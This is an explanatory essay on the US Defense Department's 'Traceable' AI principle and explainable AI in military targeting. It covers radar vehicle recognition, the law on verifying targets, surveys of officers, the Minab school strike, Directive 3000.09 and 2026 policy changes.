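# The "Traceable" principle and explainable AI in defence

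## What the principle says, and the terms needed to read it

The US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for artificial intelligence in February 2020, and they apply to business software as well as weapons. Under the third, "Traceable", the people who deal with an AI system should understand how engineers built it, what data they used and how it works in operation. Researchers in explainable AI, a field the department has funded, instead look for the reasons behind a particular output. If software marks a vehicle in a radar image as hostile, they would try to explain why it marked that vehicle, whereas traceability concerns the records behind the software.

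### The wording and how it changed

The text began as advice from the Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside advisers from industry, universities and think tanks. In July 2018 the department asked the Board to propose a set of principles. The Board approved five unanimously at a public meeting in October 2019, according to the Department of Defense's *Defense Innovation Board Recommends AI Ethical Guidelines* (2019). The Board's short report containing the proposal, *AI Principles* (2019), leaves the department free to decide what to do with it.

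In that first version, "Traceable" sets a standard for the department's "AI engineering discipline", which "should be sufficiently advanced such that technical experts" have "an appropriate understanding" of its AI systems, covering the technology itself, how people develop it and its "operational methods". This includes "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation".

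The adopted version, in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020), keeps that list almost word for word but rewrites what comes before it. Under the new wording, the department's "AI capabilities will be developed and deployed such that relevant personnel" have the understanding. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, attributed most of the differences between the two texts to lawyers. But he said that here the department had gone further than the Board, since "relevant personnel" includes more people than "technical experts", as Air Force Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* reported. On its face he was right, because an officer reading a screen in a command post is not a technical expert but may well be relevant. However, the text doesn't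 define who counts as relevant, so a programme office could choose to include only a few people.

The 2020 sentence also changed "should" to "will" and moved the subject from the state of a discipline to individual capabilities. An inspector can therefore check a particular system against it, which would have been hard with the 2019 sentence. The new version kept the word "appropriate" without defining it. Elsewhere, the Board quoted a 2016 American statement on "appropriate" human judgement over weapons, which justified the word on the grounds that no single standard fits every system. Presumably the same flexibility applies here, and a programmer needs a different understanding from a pilot. The Department of Defense (2021) reaffirmed all five principles in a memorandum with nearly identical wording, but this does not settle what force they have today.

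The other four, in their adopted form, come to this:

- **Responsible:** personnel use judgement and care, and remain responsible for how the department develops, deploys and uses AI.
- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- **Reliable:** each capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within them throughout its life.
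- **Governable:** the department builds in the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to switch off a system that misbehaves.

According to a note in the long supporting document to the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, the Board chose "traceable" over "transparent" or "explainable" to align with the principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The United States had approved those principles in May 2019, so the word already had a meaning when the Board adopted it. The G20 (2019) drew its own AI principles from the OECD's, and its text lists traceability under "Robustness, security and safety", where it covers datasets, processes and decisions over a system's life and serves later analysis and inquiry. Helping people understand an outcome falls under a separate heading, "Transparency and explainability". When ministers revised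 the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) in 2024, they moved traceability to "Accountability" and kept it separate from explainability.

The Board also separated traceability from explainability. It recommended datasheets and usage logs under "Traceable" and discussed explainable AI under "Reliable", as one possible way to verify a model. It added that the level of explanation should depend on what is at stake in the mission. No form of the word "explain" appears in either version of the five principles. The "Traceable" principle calls for an "appropriate understanding" of a system's "operational methods", and everything it goes on to list is something an organisation can write down and file. This counts against the argument that such an understanding must include why the system produces its outputs, though that argument has some force for an officer about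 to act on one.

### What a radar image contains

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds a picture of the ground from radio echoes. An aircraft or satellite sends out pulses as it moves and records the echoes along its path. A computer then combines them as though one very long antenna had collected them all, which is why the aperture is called "synthetic". The radar provides its own illumination and its pulses pass through cloud, so it works at night and in bad weather. Each pixel records how strongly one patch of ground returned the pulse, and a vehicle in a SAR image looks little like it would in a photograph.

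A radar image of a parked vehicle has three parts. The target is the vehicle's own return, typically a cluster of bright points where metal surfaces and corners reflect energy straight back. The shadow is a dark patch on the side away from the radar, where the vehicle blocked the beam. The rest is clutter, which consists of echoes from grass, soil, trees or buildings. Some researchers count everything outside the target as clutter, as in *Learning Object-Centric Representations in SAR Images with Multi-Level Feature Fusion* (2025). The shadow has a separate name because its outline depends on the vehicle's height and shape. The method in *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023) keeps some shadow edges for that reason while it suppresses clutter. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, cites earlier work by Heiligers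 and Huizing in which a network given only the shadows identified the correct vehicle type, out of ten, 77.0% of the time. A vehicle type's signature is its characteristic pattern of echoes.

### From an image to a score

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that names the type of object in sensor data. Today it usually relies on a classifier, a model that assigns an input to one of several categories and gives each category a score. Shaya's network is an example. It was trained on MSTAR, a public collection of radar images from the 1990s that shows ten vehicle types, including the T-72 tank, the ZIL-131 truck and the D7 bulldozer. Shaya used 3,671 images for training, all taken with the radar pointed 17 degrees below the horizontal, and another 3,203, taken at 15 degrees, for testing. Each image is 128 pixels square, or 16,384 numbers, and has one label.

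Inside the network the numbers pass through a stack of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and puts the sum through a simple function before handing it on. Early layers respond to small patches of the image, and later ones combine those responses over wider areas. The last layer delivers one raw number z for each category. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the raw numbers into scores that add up to one:

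pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If the three categories have raw numbers of 4 for "tank", 2 for "truck" and 1 for "bulldozer", their scores are 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%.

Training is the search for good weights. The computer runs a batch of labelled images through the network, compares the scores with the labels, and calculates a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the score for the correct category. In the earlier example, the penalty would be 0.17 if the vehicle was a tank and 2.17 if it was a truck. The computer then uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the penalty, and shifts all the weights slightly that way. Shaya's network started from weights that another team had trained on ordinary photographs, and went through the radar images 30 times in batches of 128. The weights stay fixed once training ends. The network identified the correct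 vehicle in 99.1% of the test images, averaged over three training runs.

The scores are shares among the listed categories. Unless someone has added "none of these" to the list, a vehicle of an eleventh type is still labelled as one of the ten, sometimes with a high score.

The procedure doesn't specify turrets, tracks or gun barrels either. The penalty falls whenever the correct label's score rises, whatever cue in the image caused the rise, and training ends with a very large set of weights that happen to work. This is why people call a deep network (one with many layers) a black box. They can see what goes in and what comes out but cannot follow how the network gets from one to the other. The Defense Innovation Board defines the problem as the "inability of humans to understand how AI systems reach a particular conclusion". The problem remains even when nothing about the network is secret.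 An engineer can print out every weight and repeat every multiplication for an image, but the resulting numbers will not explain the conclusion in terms of the vehicle. For radar recognisers, *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) locates the problem in both the features that the network extracts and the reasoning that its final stage applies to them. The problem also affects the department's testers. An appendix to the Defense Innovation Board's supporting document points out that only an expert can investigate the parameters after a wrong prediction, and that test teams will not have the expertise of the people who built the model.

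### Records without reasons, and reasons without records

Traceability is the ability to reconstruct how people made and used a system, from records of its data, design, tests and operation. Explainability is the ability to give a person the reasons for a particular output in terms that person can use. A system can have either without the other.

The documentation of Shaya's network is close to exemplary. The images and code are public, and the paper states the learning rate, the batch size, the number of training passes and how the data were divided, so an auditor could rebuild the network. But the documentation doesn't explain why the network labelled a particular test image a T-72. Another of Shaya's experiments shows why this matters. Shaya trained the same kind of network on the same images with the central 96 by 96 pixels set to zero, which removes the vehicle and leaves a frame of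 bare ground 16 pixels wide. This network still named the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. A network given the vehicle and almost none of the ground scored 98.5%. So the vehicle is enough for a correct label, and very often the ground is too. A network trained on whole images could use both, in proportions that may differ from one image to the next, and its documentation would be the same whatever the proportions.

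In the opposite case, a contractor might supply a recogniser that highlights the parts of the image that most influenced its result. For the vehicle on the screen, it highlights the turret and the barrel, which gives an officer a usable reason for the identification. But the contractor bought the model from a firm that no longer exists, and nobody can say which vehicles were in its training images, what angles they were shown from, or who labelled them.

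Those gaps measurably reduce accuracy. Using ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection of 40 civilian vehicle types, Shaya held the amount of training data fixed and varied the radar's downward viewing angle. Networks trained at a single angle scored between 83% and 89% on new images from that angle. Across all the combinations Shaya tried, the average fell to 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, to 39% at 30 degrees and to 26% at 45. Uneven coverage lowered accuracy further for the vehicle types left out. At the 45-degree gap, types with no training images from the test angle scored 22.4% when every other type lacked them too, but 9.0% when most other types had them, because the network labelled most of their images as better-covered types. Somebody needs to know which angles the training data covered to discount a result accordingly. The highlighted turret alone doesn't show this,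 and a wrong answer may come with a highlight that looks just as sensible.

### What a "hostile" flag contains

The "hostile" label that the software gave the vehicle combines three judgements: that something is there, that it is a vehicle of a certain type, and that it belongs to the enemy or is about to attack.

Radar recognition detects objects and classifies them by type. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the classic design, which Lincoln Laboratory proposed in 1993. A fast first pass over a large scene discards the areas that obviously hold no target. A closer look at the remaining candidates then separates real objects from natural clutter. Finally, a classifier assigns a category, a model or even what the survey calls an identity, by which it means something like telling a Boeing 737 from an Airbus A330. No stage addresses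 whose aircraft it is or what the crew intends to do.

The signature does bear on hostility, but only by way of the type and with help from facts that are not in the image. If one army in the area owns T-72s and the other does not, a good identification nearly settles whose tank it is. Russia and Ukraine both operate the T-72, and there it settles very little. If the image carries no clue to allegiance except the type, the dependence looks like this:

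P(hostile | image) = Σₜ P(type t | image) × P(hostile | type t, place, time)

In an example with invented numbers, the classifier gives 90% to "T-72" and 10% to "truck", and these scores are assumed to be sound probabilities. According to intelligence, 70% of the T-72s and 20% of the trucks in that sector are the enemy's. The chance that the vehicle is hostile is then 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 65%. A display that showed "hostile, 90%" would wrongly present the score for vehicle type as a score for allegiance. Whether the crew is about to attack is a separate question that depends mostly on what the vehicle does over time, which a single image cannot show.

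Each judgement can be wrong even when the others are right. The software can mistake a patch of rough ground for a vehicle, or a bulldozer for a tank. It can also correctly find a tank, call it a T-72 and point to the turret as its reason, but fail to recognise that the tank is friendly.

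## Why a commander wants reasons

In 2026 The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, published an article centred on one decision. At 2:47 a.m. a coalition partner's software recommends a target with a confidence of 0.94. Intelligence staff the commander has never met spent sixteen hours assembling the information behind the recommendation. The commander has ninety seconds to approve the strike, and the legal officer has thirty seconds to advise.

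If testers have found that recommendations scored at 0.94 are right 94 times in 100, the commander knows how often such recommendations are wrong, but not whether this one is. A reason would help the commander check this target, weigh the output against other intelligence, catch an error, judge when the system will fail next, and answer for the decision afterwards.

### Checking the target, and the law on doubt

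Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that its objectives are military. Several states, including the United Kingdom, have declared that they read "feasible" as what is practically possible in the circumstances at the time. Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 52 covers objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as places of worship, houses and schools. If it is doubtful whether such an object is being used to help the enemy's military action, the attacker must presume that it is not.

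The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, so these articles do not bind it as treaty law. In 2015 the Defense Department's Law of War Manual denied that customary law, which binds every state, contained any presumption of civilian status. Under a July 2023 revision, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. The treaty's test is different because its presumption applies in cases of doubt, but American and Australian commanders now begin with much the same presumption.

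None of these rules mentions software or explanations. Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, made the connection in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), arguing that a commander can hardly verify a target without knowing what information led to the recommendation and how the system weighed it. The same goes for proportionality, the rule that expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. If the software has already weighed one against the other, the commander cannot see how, and Germany has stated that "no abstract calculations" of military advantage are possible.

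A commander can verify a target without an explanation from the system that recommended it, for example by sending a drone to look. But a second look isn't always available. If the reason for a recommendation is one click away, it would be difficult to argue later that reading it was not feasible. An analyst can also use the reason to decide what to check in a second look. If the recogniser relied on a turret, the analyst can examine the turret in another image.

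### Using a reason before and after the strike

To combine a software score with other evidence, a commander has to know what went into it. Suppose a vehicle is as likely to be hostile as not before any reports arrive. A drone crew's report raises the odds that it is hostile to 4 to 1, or 80%. The software's output alone would raise them to 9 to 1, or 90%. If the two rest on separate observations, the odds multiply to 36 to 1, or 97%. But if the software used the crew's report, 97% is too high because the commander has counted one observation twice. The software's score could be the same in both cases.

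The standard example of a reason exposing an error is a network trained to distinguish huskies from wolves in photographs. David Gunning, who ran the explainable AI programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, described it in AFCEA's *AI, Please Explain Yourself*. Researchers highlighted the parts of each picture that led the network to answer "wolf" and found that they were snow, because all the wolf photographs showed snow and the husky photographs did not. (In the best-known version, from 2016, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin had chosen the photographs that way on purpose.) The network was usually right, so its accuracy on similar pictures would not have revealed the problem.

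A user who knows that the classifier relies on snow can also predict its next mistake, such as misclassifying a husky on a winter walk. Predicting errors matters more to a commander than diagnosing old ones. Shaya's radar network, which could usually name a vehicle from the bare ground around it, is a military equivalent. An officer who learned that a recogniser depended so heavily on the ground would trust it less once the fighting moved to different terrain, and could do so before the first wrong strike. The network's scores might not reveal the problem, since they can be high on unfamiliar ground too.

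After a strike, superiors, investigators and perhaps a court will ask why the commander approved it. "The turret matched, a second source agreed and the image was an hour old" is a better answer than "The software gave it 0.94" because an investigator can check each part of it, though it may turn out to be wrong. The Cove proposes a record for every such strike that names the model, its confidence, the checks the staff made and any warning about the training data. The chapter *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) argues that leaders can use confidence scores and validation procedures as "moral insulation", and that any gap in accountability comes from an institution's choices and not from the technology. Leaders could also use an explanation this way, by pointing to a plausible highlight when a strike goes wrong. The commander therefore needs to have used the reason in deciding whether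 to approve the strike, not merely received it.

### What officers say would earn their trust

These are arguments about what commanders ought to want. The American surveys of what they do want have mostly asked about other things.

For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, where the services draw their future generals and admirals from the student body. In October 2023, each officer read nine scenarios about a large war in which the Army uses a new AI system. Nine features of the system varied at random, including its precision, its autonomy, the resulting civilian deaths and who regulated it. The officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to run from 0 to 1. Nearly 100 officers gave usable answers, producing more than 800 ratings. In the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko describes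 them as a convenience sample that does not represent the wider military.

Officers' average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Trust fell to 0.47 at the highest level of civilian deaths. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation. One officer wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" from strike systems with no human to hold accountable. The survey did not include explanations among its nine features, so it cannot show how much officers would value them.

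A follow-up with nearly 500 officer cadets at American universities found that they trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when these contributed most to the mission. Officers can also approve the use of AI they don't trust, according to an earlier article by Lushenko, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023).

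In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured behaviour as well as opinions. They gave 236 West Point cadets seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten pictured aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds the cadet then received advice, described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or was still in testing. On average the cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time for the tested adviser and 4.6% for the untested one. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference (6.5% against 6.1%). A comparison group of 702 young members of the public, from nine countries, changed their answers more often, and at almost the same rate for tested and untested advisers (11.7% and 11.4%). The public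 took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so the time gap may explain some of the difference. The cadets responded to information about the adviser's testing, without receiving reasons for any individual piece of advice.

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross rebuilt the interface of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially when many civilians were at risk. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that more detailed information closed the gap, but stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations. The abstract of *Black Box Warfare*, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026),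 attributes the change to "explainable AI" features. A reader's comment under Schneier's post describes these as three items of source data, which would make them closer to an analyst's footnotes than to a highlighted turret. The study is the best evidence so far that soldiers respond to reasons. But it showed that explanations made participants more willing to approve strikes, which is an improvement only if the targets are sound. Testing whether explanations lead to better decisions would require a different sort of experiment.

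### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country. UN and Iranian officials said at least 168 people were killed, over 100 of them under the age of twelve (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*). The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Amnesty International concluded from satellite images that the building had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016.

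American forces were choosing targets with help from the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines image recognition with other intelligence. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that in an earlier demonstration an Army corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. Georgia Tech (2026), citing The Washington Post, reports that 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours. It adds that the military combined Maven with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to find and prioritize targets. None of this establishes that the software helped select the school.

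In March Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Even if they do, it remains unclear what they would base those decisions on. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

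Suppose the file on this building dated from before the wall. A recogniser working on an image of that age would have found a building inside a naval compound. An explanation of its output could have accurately shown that the model relied on the perimeter and the neighbouring military buildings, but the building would still have been a school. The approving officer would have needed to know the date of the image, its source, and when anyone had last compared it with a newer one. A useful reason therefore has to cover the age and source of the intelligence as well as the model's use of it.

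The lesson is narrow and would hold even if no AI had been involved. A human analyst with the same old file could have made the same mistake, so Minab is not evidence that an unexplained model killed anybody. The presumption in Article 52 also does little to protect a school if the attacker's file does not identify it as one.

### The case against requiring reasons

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the American ethicist Alex John London made an influential argument for valuing accuracy over explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anybody knew how it worked, and how lithium steadies mood is still unclear. They were justified because the drugs worked, while plausible theories about mechanisms have often misled doctors. By the same logic, a diagnostic system that has proved accurate deserves more trust than a less accurate but explainable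 one. The West Point cadets seem to share this view.

London's argument depends on tests that resemble the conditions of use, and London would limit such systems to tasks on which people have validated them. Such tests are hard to arrange for war. An enemy who learns what a recogniser looks for will hide it or build decoys, which isn't a problem when scanning for tumours. Even without an enemy, Shaya's networks lost most of their accuracy at viewing angles far from those in their training images. High average accuracy also doesn't establish that a particular target is correct. A system whose recommendations were right 95% of the time, the figure that the war-college officer had in mind, would produce 50 wrong targets in a day of 1,000, and the duty to verify applies to each attack separately. Nor does testing the recogniser reveal the age of the files people feed it. London is still right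 that a buyer would do better with a well-tested system that gives no reasons than with an untested one that does.

A different objection is that commanders already rely on minds whose reasoning they cannot inspect. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, compares an opaque AI system to a combat assault dog. The handler can't find out the dog's reasons, but after long training together knows when it will behave and when it may not, and can predict its behaviour better than an animal psychologist could. Wood can immediately tell apart six kinds of sniffing by Wood's own dog, but doubts that a stranger could do so even with a detailed written description.

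The comparison is useful but limited. Wood learned to read Buddy on daily walks, where he soon found out what the sniffing meant, but a targeting officer may never learn whether a destroyed vehicle was hostile. A supplier can also retrain or replace a model between one shift and the next, whereas Buddy remains the same dog. The Cove advises staff to flag a recommendation when the model behind it has recently been changed. A commander can ask human analysts which image they used, how old it is and what else the object might be. Their answers are not an exact record of their thinking, because people do invent reasons after the fact, but they contain claims that somebody can check. The Lieber Institute article adds that neural networks process information so differently from people that more knowledge of the mathematics would not make them intelligible. If so, experience of how colleagues make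 mistakes will be a poor guide to how a network makes them.

Time also limits how much an explanation can tell a commander. Wood points out that an explanation short enough to read in combat will leave out many of the subtle factors behind an output, while one that includes them will overload the reader. In 2024, +972 Magazine reported that Israeli officers in the Gaza war took about 20 seconds to approve targets from a system called Lavender. The Israeli military rejected the magazine's figures as baseless, and Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably incorrect.

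The objection is decisive for a ship's gun firing at an incoming missile, but for most other targets the speed is partly a matter of choice. Shereshevsky notes that the law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 targets a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. A force that cannot examine 50 a day can lawfully strike fewer. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but many teams worked in parallel, so this is not the time that any one officer had. There is also more time to check a building, because it does not move, and the wall at Minab had been standing for about ten years.

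When a commander really has only ninety seconds, the reason has to be short. The Cove suggests a spoken exchange in which the operator states the recommendation, its confidence, the model's identifier and a flag for the origin of the data, and the commander acknowledges each before authorising the strike. The legal officer has five questions, the last of which is what the commander would ask with ten more seconds. Neither the exchange nor the questions explain how the network reached its output, but they are quick and cover the information that would have mattered if the Minab file was old.

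Wood's broadest claim is that explainability matters much less for military AI than its advocates suppose. Many autonomous weapons, such as anti-radiation missiles that home in on enemy radar emissions, contain no AI. Other systems are simple enough to understand, and when a weapon operates without supervision, nobody is there to read its explanations during the mission. Wood thinks the people who deploy a system need to be able to predict its behaviour, which they learn to do by training with it. Wood attributes the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the USS Vincennes in 1988 to failures of teamwork rather than to an opaque machine. Explanations can also do harm. Wood cites an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which the parts of a picture highlighted as evidence of a Siberian husky look almost the same as those highlighted as evidence of a transverse flute. Officials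 might also treat explainability as a formality and give the system to people who barely know it.

The points about missiles and unsupervised weapons are sound, but they don't apply to software like Maven, which produces recommendations for a person to accept or reject. Explanations can also help users predict what a system will do. Knowing that the classifier relied on the snow behind the wolves lets a user predict failures that nobody has yet seen, and that a crew trained with the system only in winter would not discover through experience. The flute example is a serious warning, but it seems a better argument for testing explanations before issuing them than for doing without them.

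Wood recommends explanations for the engineers who design these systems and investigate their mistakes. The remaining disagreement is over who else should have them. A commander with ninety seconds probably should not be studying a heat map, but the intelligence staff who spent sixteen hours on the target had time to study one and could have passed on anything that looked wrong.

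## What developers must provide, and how binding it is

A commander can read the reasons for a system's recommendation only if its developers built it to explain its recommendations. The 2020 principle doesn't require contractors to do that or to hand over any particular document. The Department of Defense turned the principle into an instruction for weapons in January 2023, when Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved a new version of Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. The new version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), says the technologies and data sources behind a weapon must be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel".

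### Which systems the directive covers

The directive applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, from design to use. An autonomous weapon can choose and attack targets by itself once someone activates it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, though it may find, identify and rank potential targets on its own.

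A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. So a munition sent against one column of T-72s is semi-autonomous, while a munition that attacks any T-72 its recogniser finds is autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) says it is unclear whether a class as broad as "any armored vehicle" could qualify as a group, but the directive's glossary rules that out. A better example of ambiguity, also from the article, is a drone swarm sent against a formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, the definition doesn't settle whether the swarm may attack them individually.

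The classification also depends on how the military intends to use a weapon. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but according to Just Security, the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. Under the directive, a weapon remains semi-autonomous if nobody intends it to run in an autonomous mode, even if its software allows it. Commanders may not later use it autonomously without the approval an autonomous weapon needs.

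The directive excludes cyber tools, unarmed vehicles, mines and systems that are not weapons. The last exclusion matters most here because software like Maven recommends a target, and a person then orders a separate weapon to strike it. On a plain reading, the explainability clause does not cover that recommendation. A lawyer could argue that targeting software is part of the weapon system, since the Pentagon's dictionary defines that term to include related equipment. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the whole chain from sensor to strike should count as a weapon system, but that this would require a new definition.

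### What the clause asks for

Even for weapons, the clause requires less than the word "explainable" suggests. It requires that people, rather than the system, be able to explain the technologies and data sources. An engineer who could describe a network, its training images and its test results would arguably satisfy it without knowing why the network classified a particular vehicle as a T-72. On a stricter reading, "technologies" could include how the model reaches an output. This reading would be strongest for a weapon that could kill the wrong people, because the directive ties the requirement to the consequences of an unintended attack. But the directive defines none of the three adjectives, and it requires only "appropriate" technologies and data sources.

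It is more specific about the operator's controls. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand and must show which actions are theirs and which the system will perform. It must also give feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements do not include showing why the system chose a target.

### Two reviews, and who can waive them

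Most autonomous weapons need senior approval twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development, which begins roughly when a programme has a preliminary design. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman must approve it again. If later changes to its algorithms, targets or surroundings take it outside the earlier approval, it must go through both reviews again.

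Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. So are supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles, and systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic means, such as jamming, against equipment. The department's acquisition rules must require programmes to document why an exemption applies before development and before fielding.

Reviewers must verify seven things at each stage. Before development, these include the scope for human judgement, the risks to people and objects that are not targets, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they include the test results, the operators' training, the interface, arrangements for monitoring changes in the data the weapon receives, and the final legal review. The explainability clause is on neither list. At both stages reviewers must check that any AI is consistent with the 2020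 principles, but those principles do not use the word "explainability". A weapon could therefore pass both reviews without anyone asking whether its outputs can be explained, although a conscientious reviewer might ask anyway.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the reviews. The design requirements still apply after a waiver, but senior officials no longer check that they have been met. Outsiders cannot tell how strictly the department applies the process. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 rewrite clarified the rules without adding major new limits.

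### From policy to contract

The directive binds the department's own offices, while a company's obligations come from its contract. A programme office therefore has to turn "explainable" into contract requirements that a supplier can meet and a tester can check. The directive made the research under secretary and the Chief Digital and AI Officer responsible for writing "concrete, testable requirements" for the principles, which suggests that the department did not yet have a full set in January 2023.

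Two other documents add some detail. The Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway of June 2022 divided the work of applying the principles among the department's offices. One task was to develop standard contract language under which vendors would provide documentation. The directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the pathway. The Responsible AI Toolkit, released in November 2023, gives project teams questions to answer at each stage of a system's life, and its "Log for Traceability" step has them record their work as they go. A team that completes the toolkit should have much of what an auditor would want. But the toolkit is voluntary, so a contractor that ignores it breaks no rule unless the contract requires its use.

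### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of what the administration now calls the Department of War, ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first". His strategy (Department of War, 2026) redefines "responsible AI" under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Models must be free of ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and of suppliers' usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Neither requirement concerns record-keeping or explanations of a model's outputs. Hegseth gave officials 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity and 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into the department's contracts for AI services.

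The strategy also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive non-statutory requirements. Hegseth's list of blockers to eliminate includes obstacles in testing and certification. Directive 3000.09 and the 2020 principles are policy, not statute, so on a literal reading the board could waive either. It is unclear whether the board could bypass the directive's own procedure, which leaves waivers to the Deputy Secretary.

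New commercial models are to reach the forces within 30 days of their public release, and a supplier's ability to meet this target becomes a primary criterion for buying its models. The target is meant for general-purpose models, not for the recogniser inside a missile. But one of the strategy's seven flagship projects will develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". In that work, staff could face a new model every few months. The error rates that testers measured on the old model may not hold for the new one, and the staff's sense of when to distrust the old model may not carry over either. Each new model would also start out as an adviser still in testing, and the West Point cadets gave less weight to such an adviser.

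The strategy requires some documentation. Programme managers must obtain enough detail about a system's interfaces for another firm to connect its own components without the main contractor's help. The services must also keep catalogues of their data and deliver them within 30 days. This documentation would help an engineer replace a model or find a dataset, but it wouldn't show which data a supplier used to train the model.

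### NSPM-11

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, requires agencies to ensure that their AI for national security is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A reliable system performs as required under given conditions, and a robust one continues to do so as conditions change. People can shape the internal behaviour of a steerable system towards given objectives, and can monitor and correct the operation and outcomes of a controllable one. The memorandum mentions neither traceability nor explainability.

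It still implies some record-keeping, because nobody can monitor a system's outcomes without recording them. Agencies must also ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can materially modify a system the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would help with a problem raised in The Cove, which is that staff can flag a recently changed model only if somebody has told them about the change. However, these would be records of the system in operation, and they could be complete even if nobody in the government had seen the model's training data.

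The memorandum requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with exceptions lasting no more than a year. It also rescinded the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on the same subject and its attached guidance. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, described the result as a sweeping revision of the earlier guardrails.

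### Whether the directive and the principles still stand

NSPM-11 gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09. In late July Just Security described the update as pending. By early December there was still no clear public sign that the department had issued it, though it could have done so without publishing it. The 2023 text, which includes the explainability clause, is therefore the latest known version. The update must be consistent with NSPM-11, but the memorandum does not require the department to keep or delete the clause.

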